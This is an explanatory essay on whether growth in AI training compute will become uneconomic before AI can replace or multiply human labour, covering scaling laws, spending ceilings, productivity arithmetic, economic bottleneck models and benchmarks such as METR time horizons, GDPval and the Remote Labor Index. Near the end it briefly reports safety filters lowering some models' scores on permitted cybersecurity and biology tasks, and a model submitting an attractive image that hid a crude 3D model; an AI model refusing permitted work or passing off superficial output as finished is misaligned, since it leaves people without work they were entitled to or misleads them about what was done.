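# Will the growth of AI training compute become uneconomic before AI can replace or multiply human labour?

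## The question and the quantities it depends on

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT run on models, which are very large mathematical functions that developers shape by training them on examples rather than by writing rules by hand. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the amount used for the largest models has grown several times over each year since about 2010. Much of the improvement in AI over those years came from that growth. The cost of training has also risen, and it cannot keep multiplying every year forever. The question is whether the next increase in training will stop being worth its cost, or become too expensive for anyone to finance, before AI can replace or multiply workers. Replacing workers means doing their jobs without them, and multiplying them means raising output per worker by a stated factor, such as ten.

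The usual way of framing this question comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explained in a 2022 guide to the report that Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a model with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when some project could afford that much computation by combining three trends that forecasters still argue about: better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend.

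### What training is, and why developers keep buying more of it

A model is a network of simple processing units, and its parameters are the strengths of the connections between them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total for one model is its training compute. A common approximation, used in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), is six operations per parameter per token of training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Doubling both numbers quadruples the total. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and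 colleagues, 2026), the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, and the computing for a leading run cost about $500 million.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards success. Many of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming. Both stages count towards training compute.

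Training compute excludes two other uses of chips. One is inference compute, the computation that a finished model uses each time somebody runs it. "Reasoning" models need a lot of it because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use, so inference can easily end up costing more. Hao and Merrill put inference at two operations per parameter per token, which means that inference has used as much compute as training once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on.

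Experimental compute is what researchers use for trials, such as small runs that test a new method before they use it in a final training run. Bengio and colleagues report that research and development takes up most of what AI companies spend on compute. A company with a fixed total budget can therefore still enlarge its final training run for a while by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) suggested that leading companies could keep training compute growing at its old pace for another year or two in this way, even as growth in their total stock of chips slowed.

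Developers buy more compute mainly because of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. When a developer enlarges a model and its training data together, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. A larger training run therefore has fairly predictable results, unlike most new research ideas. The historical record is another reason. Many of the methods that succeeded in the past fifteen years had existed for decades, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to Cotra's report, and became competitive only when researchers could run them with far more compute.

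The gains from additional compute shrink, though. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute, whereas adding a fixed amount was once enough. A technology can therefore keep improving with scale and still become a bad investment.

### Three kinds of limit

People who predict that scaling will "hit a wall" can mean quite different things by it.

A technical wall is a point past which training with more compute, even ten times as much, produces no better model. The scaling laws instead predict that more compute will keep improving models, by smaller and smaller amounts, as long as there is fresh data to train on. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) wrote that progress then "continues its logarithmic slog at an exponential expense rather than genuinely plateauing".

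A physical limit is a shortage of something that training needs, which prevents a run even if the developer has the money for it. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and the unavoidable delays as signals pass through larger systems of chips. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the largest at that time, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint to bind, followed by chip manufacturing. The analysis did not cover whether anyone would choose to pay for such a run.

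A spending ceiling is the level beyond which more training spending is possible but not worth its cost, or beyond which nobody will finance it. Hao and Merrill model the first case. In their model, a better product attracts more customers and commands a higher price, but a larger AI model costs more to train and run. A firm that maximises profit stops when the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost, even though more compute would still improve the AI model. Financing can set a lower ceiling, since a project may promise a good return and still need more money than investors will advance. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would never exceed one per cent of the largest country's annual output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* put this limit at $233 billion, based on the size of the US economy in 2021.

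These categories overlap. A developer who plans three to five years ahead can pay for new power stations, so a shortage of power is partly a matter of cost and delay. Forecasts also often blur the categories. In one of the 2030 scenarios that Bengio and colleagues present, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, AI progress stalls. The possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, trouble obtaining computing resources, and a fall in investment. The distinction matters because a larger budget can't overcome a technical limit, while a spending limit can rise as soon as AI products start to earn more.

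Growth in training compute also depends on what happens to spending after it reaches the ceiling. Spending could stop rising altogether. Or, if the ceiling is a share of national output, as in Cotra's report, spending would go from multiplying every year or two to growing at the pace of the economy. Training compute would keep growing in both cases, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Nesov estimates that the compute of a leading training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and that with flat funding the rate would fall to about 1.4-fold, the pace at which hardware improves. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase that he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. If spending rose by 3 per cent a year with the economy, it would still take about 21 years. For a forecast of the next decade, the end of rapid growth in spending therefore matters much more than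 whether spending then stays flat or grows with the economy.

### The accounting

Two multiplications connect money to AI ability:

- training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar
- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

"Dollars" here means the cost of the computation used in one training run, not the cost of building the data centre. The construction cost is many times larger, and the owner spreads it over years of training runs and paying customers. Nesov's figures, such as $140 billion for a system in 2028, are construction costs. "Operations per dollar" means the price-performance of hardware.

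Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of ability needs, so a threefold gain cuts the compute needed to a third. Better network designs, training methods and data all contribute. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define effective compute as compute times the quality of AI algorithms, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the same product in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

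Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run this year, which buys 10²⁷ operations, and keeps the same budget afterwards. Suppose also that hardware price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year. These are round numbers, but both are within the range of published estimates. After two years, the same $1 billion buys about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, each as useful as nine with the original algorithms. Effective compute has risen 18-fold with no increase in spending. Reaching that level with the original chips and algorithms would have cost $18 billion.

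The model's ability would keep rising after spending stopped growing. It would not be 18 times as capable, because ability rises much more slowly than effective compute. But a spending ceiling alone doesn't show that AI will fail to replace or multiply human labour.

The formula relies on algorithmic efficiency, which nobody observes directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually infer it from the growth in ability that growth in compute does not account for, much as economists infer technical progress from the growth that capital and labour do not account for. Multiplying the two terms also assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same factor at every scale. If an improvement helps large runs far more than small ones, the terms are not really separate, and the frozen-budget example is too generous.

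### The two cases

Those who expect the money to run out first point to how much the next few generations of AI would cost to train. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of models to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each, and warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. Nesov estimates that a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if the trend holds, and he thinks the second figure "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has crossed important thresholds of ability by then. Better algorithms might not make up for slower growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if efficiency gains come mainly from innovations that pay off at large scale, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well, partly because researchers could no longer run the experiments that reveal which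 ideas work. On this view, AI could stall as a very useful assistant and take decades to advance further. Nesov can't rule this out but doesn't particularly expect it.

The opposing case is that the amount it makes sense to spend rises as AI improves, because better AI automates more tasks and earns more revenue, which pays for better AI. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis put the world's total pay for labour at about $60 trillion a year and argued that investing trillions of dollars would make sense for a system that could capture even a fraction of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute could grow another 10,000-fold before it reaches limits such as power, and that more efficient algorithms could add a factor of 1,000, for a ten-million-fold increase in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says cost may slow progress only slightly if that progress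 comes mostly from new algorithms.

The $60 trillion argument is weaker than it first looks, because it justifies the investment only once AI that can substitute for workers is within reach. Investors have to fund the earlier models without knowing how many more there will be. Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times expects them to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before funding the next. If so, continued investment depends a good deal on what the intermediate models earn. The 10,000-fold figure is an estimate of what physical limits allow, and it likewise assumes that someone will pay.

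The two sides mostly accept the same accounting. They part over five estimates:

1. The good-enough threshold, meaning the level of ability, at a stated price and reliability, that would settle the question in AI's favour. A system that makes programmers twice as productive may be close to hand while one that replaces them is not.
2. The returns to compute, or how much closer to that threshold each further multiplication of effective compute brings a model.
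3. The spending ceiling, and whether it rises as AI earns more.
4. The growth of algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates run from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which is an uncomfortable range for a number that compounds.
5. Whether that growth depends on compute. If it does, a slowdown in spending costs the developer twice.

The frozen budget shows how much the fifth estimate can matter. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and once conditions settle, efficiency's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of experimental compute. If growth in the developer's compute fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, efficiency growth would fall from threefold to about 1.3-fold a year, and the two-year gain in effective compute would be less than fourfold instead of 18-fold. This result assumes that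 progress is limited by a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers, human or artificial, to think of them. Whitfill and colleagues themselves call that assumption contestable.

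## Deciding what counts as good enough

Forecasters disagree widely about what counts as good enough. Most of their arguments are about ability, but price and reliability matter too. An AI system will not replace a worker if it does the job well but costs ten times the wage, or if it is cheap but fails two times in five.

### Four thresholds, from low to high

The lowest threshold is financial. AI meets it when a company's revenue from AI, minus the cost of serving customers, covers the next round of training, which can be checked from the company's accounts alone. Investors who fund AI one generation at a time apply something like this test, and GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment, has a similar loop in which AI's output leads to further spending on compute. The test sets no standard for price or reliability beyond what customers will accept, so AI can pass it without matching any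 worker.

A tenfold gain in output per worker is a much higher bar, and it suits people who expect AI to remain a tool that somebody directs. If demand stayed the same, an employer would then need one worker in place of ten, and the other nine would no longer be needed, just as if AI had replaced them. A trial could test for the gain by giving AI to one group of workers and not to another, then comparing how much finished work of equal quality each group delivers over a few months, counting the time spent on checking and repairs. The AI could be fairly expensive. Even if it cost as much as the worker's wage, the cost of each unit of output would fall to a fifth. But it would have to be very reliable, as the arithmetic below shows.

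Many AI forecasters set the threshold at replacing a remote worker, someone who does their whole job on a computer. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used a similar definition to compare several researchers' predictions: AI can automate most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledged that this definition only loosely fit some of the researchers' predictions. The obvious test is to give the system a remote worker's job, with the same manager, files and vague instructions, and see after some months whether the employer would keep it. Other forecasters watch for the automation of AI research, because it could speed up everything that comes after.

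Existing tests cover only part of that. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts on a subset of them. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, but they come with full instructions and leave out work that depends on communication between people, so a system could win every comparison and still be very bad at working with colleagues. To replace the remote worker, the system's total cost, including supervision, must be no more than the worker's wage. It must also be about as reliable as the person it replaces, because there may be nobody else to catch its mistakes.

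The highest threshold is replacement in nearly all occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding version of it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasters predicted when more than half of the Institute's own panel would agree that such a system exists. A footnote sets a different bar, which is beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

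The Institute is lenient on price, though, allowing the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. At that price, most employers would keep the human. Kording and Marinescu (2025) report in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, that the price of a given AI task has been halving roughly every six months. If that pace continues, a fivefold gap would close in about 14 months.

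The definition also leaves out physical work, although 30 to 44 per cent of American workers have physical jobs by the measures that Kording and Marinescu collect. Cotra's threshold, an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, is also near the top of the range, although it is defined by AI's effect on the economy rather than by which jobs AI can do.

### What it takes to multiply a worker's output

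Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the time in a job, at no cost, and the rest of the job stays as it was. The worker now needs only 1 − *s* of the original time, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI takes over half of a job, output doubles. At 80 per cent it rises fivefold, at 90 per cent tenfold and at 99 per cent a hundredfold. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The step from 80 to 90 per cent adds more output than the first 80 per cent did.

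AI's share of the work is never quite free, however, because somebody has to check it and redo what fails. Patwardhan and colleagues measured both costs on 220 of their tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI model's attempt at it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, took about four and a half minutes, which looks like a 90-fold gain in speed. But graders preferred its work to the human expert's only 39 per cent of the time. If the professional reviews each attempt and does the task over whenever the attempt falls short, the expected time in minutes is

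4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

and the gain is 404/360, or about 1.12-fold. Letting the model try again until an attempt passes raises it to 1.39-fold. Even a model that never failed would give only about 3.6-fold, because reviewing takes more than a quarter as long as doing the work. By the same formula, a model has to succeed at least 28 per cent of the time before it saves any time at all. The older GPT-4o succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time and would have slowed the professional down.

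This standard is strict in some respects. An attempt counts as a failure unless it beats an expert's work, and when other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. They rated only about 29 per cent of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If only those count as failures, the success rate passes 80 per cent and the gain rises to about 2.2-fold. The comparison also ignores the fact that employers review human work. But roughly 3 per cent of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation leaves out the damage when such an error goes unnoticed.

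The two calculations combine into one. Let *k* be the time spent running and checking the AI's work, as a share of the time the worker would have needed to do it, and let *w* be the share of attempts that pass. Then

gain = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*(*k* + 1 − *w*)]

The table gives the gain for different values. The last column uses the GPT-5 figures, and the middle two are invented.

| Share of the job that AI takes over | No checking, no failures | Checking 2%, success 99% | Checking 10%, success 90% | Checking 28%, success 39% |
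|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 25 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

If AI succeeds at only 90 per cent of tasks, it cannot deliver a tenfold productivity gain, however much of the job it takes over, because redoing the failed tenth takes a tenth of the original time and leaves none for checking. Raising reliability from 90 to 99 per cent therefore matters far more for large gains than the nine-point difference suggests. Work that a computer can check, such as software with good automatic tests, avoids much of this problem, so large gains will probably appear there first.

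### What AI has to earn to pay for more training

The self-financing threshold depends on how much AI costs. If all of AI's data centres, chips and research cost a trillion dollars a year, far more than any single training run, that would be about 1.7 per cent of the world's wages. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and labour receives about half of it, which gives the $60 trillion wage bill that Epoch AI used in its 2024 analysis.

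This fraction, which optimists usually have in mind, is too low. Developers also have to pay for running the models and for their staff. If that takes half of their revenue, they need $2 trillion, or 3.3 per cent of the wage bill. Customers also won't pay developers everything they save. If they pay a third of the value of the labour saved, AI has to save $6 trillion of labour a year, or 10 per cent of the wage bill. The half and the third are guesses, but the estimate has to include some allowance for each.

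For comparison, Kording and Marinescu cite a survey of American adults in late 2024 in which generative AI saved 1.4 per cent of working time across the whole population. The same saving across the world's wage bill would be worth about $840 billion a year, less than the trillion even if developers had collected all of it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI can save now, but it does show that 10 per cent is a demanding threshold.

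A trillion dollars looks harder to earn from a narrower market. Workers in the 44 occupations covered by GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and a trillion dollars is a third of that. Developers would have to sell well beyond American office work, or earn money that doesn't come out of wages, such as from advertising or products that no worker makes today. Total wages are therefore a useful comparison for AI revenue, but they don't limit it.

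The threshold also rises with spending, and a few more rounds of growth would bring the lowest threshold close to the highest. If the annual bill tripled three more times, from $1 trillion to $27 trillion, it would equal 45 per cent of everything the world pays its workers, before allowing for running costs or the customers' share. Modest improvements to office work might pay for the $1 trillion, but only replacing people on a huge scale would pay for the $27 trillion.

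### Bottlenecks

This applies to a whole economy as well as to one worker, but in an economy the part that stays slow may be an entire industry. Economists call such a part a bottleneck, and they disagree about how long bottlenecks last.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy as many kinds of work, each of which can be done by people or by computers using some amount of compute. Restrepo defines AGI to mean that this amount is finite for every kind of work, including physical work. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His likely examples are energy production, logistics and science. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and possibly the work of academic economists.

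His main result is that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If one were left to people, computers would produce more and more of everything else while the human part stayed limited by the population, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. Once every bottleneck is automated, output grows in proportion to compute. Wages can't rise above the cost of the compute that would do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. But people may keep working, and in the model their total wages end up higher than before AGI. The number of occupations that still employ people is therefore a poor test of whether AI has become good enough.

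Restrepo also distinguishes what is feasible from what is worthwhile. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $200 of compute and the accountant earns $50, automation is feasible but nobody will do it. If the price of compute halves every two years, the employer switches after four. Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition, in which AI takes over jobs gradually as compute accumulates. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and each job is automated as soon as somebody works out how. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's compute would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The stock of chips has grown enormously since, and software needn't imitate a whole brain to do the accounts, but it is easy to imagine from these figures that AI could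 be capable of every job while there is too little compute for it to do most of them.

The model assumes that AGI arrives and that compute grows without bound, which are more or less the points in dispute. It describes what follows once AI is good enough, so it can't be used to judge whether developers will build such AI before further training becomes uneconomic.

Kording and Marinescu are less sure that the last bottleneck ever goes. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Total output *Y* depends on physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*:

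*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output, and ρ measures how easily one kind of output can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements. Then as *I* grows without limit and *P* stays fixed, the second term approaches zero and output levels off at τ^(1/ρ)*P*. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. For example, better software can help a car factory waste less steel, but the factory still needs steel to make cars.

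The height of the plateau matters more than its existence. If physical output initially accounts for a share *p* of the value of production, the formula puts the plateau at *p*^(1/ρ) times the starting output. Kording and Marinescu's baseline is an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. With *p* at 30 per cent, output could grow about sixfold before saturating, and with *p* at 50 per cent, nearly threefold. In either case the economy could not grow tenfold, but it could grow enough to support a larger AI industry than anyone has yet tried to finance.

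The height of the plateau is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, with *p* at 30 per cent, output grows a little over threefold. At 0.9, the top of the range that Kording and Marinescu try for complements, it could grow about 50,000-fold, which is no practical limit. Above 1 there is no plateau even in theory. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu borrow 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. That is a sensible stopgap, but weak support for a claim about the limits of AI. The plateau also assumes fixed physical output, but a richer economy would build more machines. Their deeper disagreement with Restrepo is about robots, because he assumes that compute will eventually take over physical work, while they expect robots to improve much more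 slowly than software.

They also point to evidence that AI's effects have been small so far. Studies of particular tasks and occupations found productivity gains of 15 to 56 per cent, whereas surveys of whole workforces found time savings of a few per cent among users. This evidence is equally consistent with saturation and with early chatbots that most people hardly used, so it is little help in deciding which explanation is right.

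Others reply that partial automation already pays, even where bottlenecks remain. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional working unaided on a GDPval task cost $361. Having the professional try GPT-5 once, review the result and redo the task if the model failed lowered that to about $306, of which the developer charged less than a dollar for the model. So a model that lost most of its comparisons with experts, and made them only 12 per cent faster, could still save about $55 a task. If the same 15 per cent saving held across all the work in the 44 occupations GDPval covers, it would come to about $450 billion a year in the United States alone. It surely wouldn't hold so widely, because the tasks are tidier than most real work. Still, the reply shows that AI can earn serious money without clearing every bottleneck. It doesn't show that AI will get past a tenfold gain, because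 the remaining human work limits gains of that size.

### One system, several verdicts

Suppose that training spending stops growing in a year when AI can attempt the tasks that fill 90 per cent of working time in remote jobs. It succeeds at 90 per cent of them, and checking its work takes 10 per cent of the time a person would need to do the task. The table shows that output per worker in those jobs then rises 3.6-fold. Suppose also that remote work makes up a third of the world's wage bill, or $20 trillion, and that every employer adopts the system.

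The gain frees 72 per cent of remote workers' time, worth about $14 trillion a year. If customers pay a third of that and developers spend half of their revenue on running costs, $2.4 trillion is left, more than twice a trillion-dollar training budget. Forecasters who agree about the technology and the money can still disagree about whether AI succeeded before compute growth ended, because they chose different thresholds. One who required AI to finance its own training would say that it did. One who required AI to multiply labour tenfold would say that it didn't, although it would have met a threefold requirement. One who required AI to replace remote workers would also say that it didn't, because more than a quarter of the human hours remain. So would one who set the threshold at nearly all occupations, whatever the figures for remote work.

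The fairest reading of "multiply" is the tenfold gain, with all the checking counted, and the fairest reading of "replace" is the replacement of a remote worker at or below the wage. AI needs to reach only one of these thresholds. Passing the self-financing threshold only pays for another round of training, so it is a condition for getting further rather than an answer in itself. Replacement in nearly all occupations goes beyond the question.

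## Measuring how close present systems are to doing people's work

Researchers test how close AI is to these thresholds in several ways. Some compare models with people on well-defined programming tasks. Others test models on pieces of paid work, or track what companies and freelancers produce once they have AI. The results vary widely. In November 2026, the best score was 41 per cent on a test built from freelance projects and 12 per cent on one that simulated longer professional work.

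### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without help, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

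The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays professionals to make an attempt, and it averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the time a person needs, *t*:

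*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon and the 99 per cent horizon is about a hundredth of it. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, but 99 per cent only of tasks that take about ten minutes. Tenfold gains in output need reliability close to 99 per cent, so the 50 per cent horizon makes models look much more useful than they are.

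METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success and reports very similar trends for both. It doesn't publish one at 99 per cent because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024, doubling every 89 days according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

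METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it has too few long ones. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When the model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

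Even a reliable 16-hour horizon wouldn't mean that a model can do two days of an employee's work. The task times come from people who were new to each project, like a freelancer or a new hire, and somebody who already knew the code would usually be much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that AI agents, which are models set up to take many actions on their own, did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when the grading covered the work as a whole. AI is also strong at software compared with other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar trends but different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

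A 50 per cent success rate can include some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks it would always complete could hand those over with little checking, but otherwise somebody has to check all the work.

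### Tests built from paid work

GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to ordinary office work, but it is now nearly too easy for the best models. GPT-4o's work matched or beat the human expert's in 13.7 per cent of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best result by February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent, made up of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. If GPT-5.2 Pro's work takes as long to check as GPT-5's did, the formula for output per worker gives a gain of about 1.5-fold, or 1.8-fold if ties count as successes, compared with 1.12-fold for GPT-5.

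Later results are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, which has longer assignments. That doesn't show how either model compares with a person. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, runs its own version that compares models with one another. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means it would win about 44 per cent of comparisons between the two. It took about half as many steps per task, so it may have stopped too early.

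The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that clients bought on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, music, data analysis and web applications. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less. An AI model gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare what it produces with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

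| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) gives the starting figure, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), a Dutch news article on the ranking of 10 November, gives the latest. A single model, which Anthropic had announced the day before, holds the record. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent each. The Center for AI Safety says that the top score is doubling every three months, but this cannot continue for much longer because the score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

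Part of the rise reflects better testing. Early runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software, as Brand and Burnham point out. By July 2026 the models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better testing can't explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 8.3 and 6.3 per cent under the July conditions. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project to allow for its higher computation prices, while the other two had $50.

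The budgets also give a rough upper limit on the computing cost of each acceptable result. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result cost about $950, far more than freelancers charged on average. With the same budget, Fable 5.2's success rate would lower that to about $363, which is below the average freelance price but above the median of $200. These figures exclude the time someone spends checking which results are acceptable.

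Software can't yet take over that checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it.

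### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best AI models matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of GDPval's tasks but about 4 per cent of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, so the difference must come from the work itself. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, while a large share of the Remote Labor Index's projects involve pictures, video and 3D models, which AI handles less well. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* adds that GDPval's instructions are detailed, whereas freelance clients often leave things out.

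Brand and Burnham also mention length as a possible reason for the gap, since the freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. But the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on the longer freelance projects than on the shorter ones, so length probably explains little of it. The finding is also a reason for caution about METR's horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer. That assumption works well enough in programming but less well across remote work as a whole, where a model may fail to transcribe a short piece of music yet finish in minutes a digital artwork that would take a person hours.

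If much of the gap comes from weakness with visual material, better models and software can close it quickly, and the jump to 41 per cent suggests that they are doing so. The projects that remain hardest involve many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

Finding the relevant information is a separate difficulty, and two results from autumn 2026 show how much it matters. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), a study by the AI-data company Mercor, gave 12 junior accountants simplified, well-defined accounting tasks. They averaged about 37 per cent, and most attempts took them between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. The 12 per cent score comes from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that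 covers 11 high-value fields. One of its finance tasks concerns the purchase of a snack company, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

Neither result comes from a neutral party. Mercor earns its money from AI. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) notes that GDPx's tasks come from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and these start-ups benefit when models appear to need more of it. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and SemiAnalysis published its results a week before Fable 5.2 came out. Still, the gap between perfect and near-zero scores is too large for these factors to explain.

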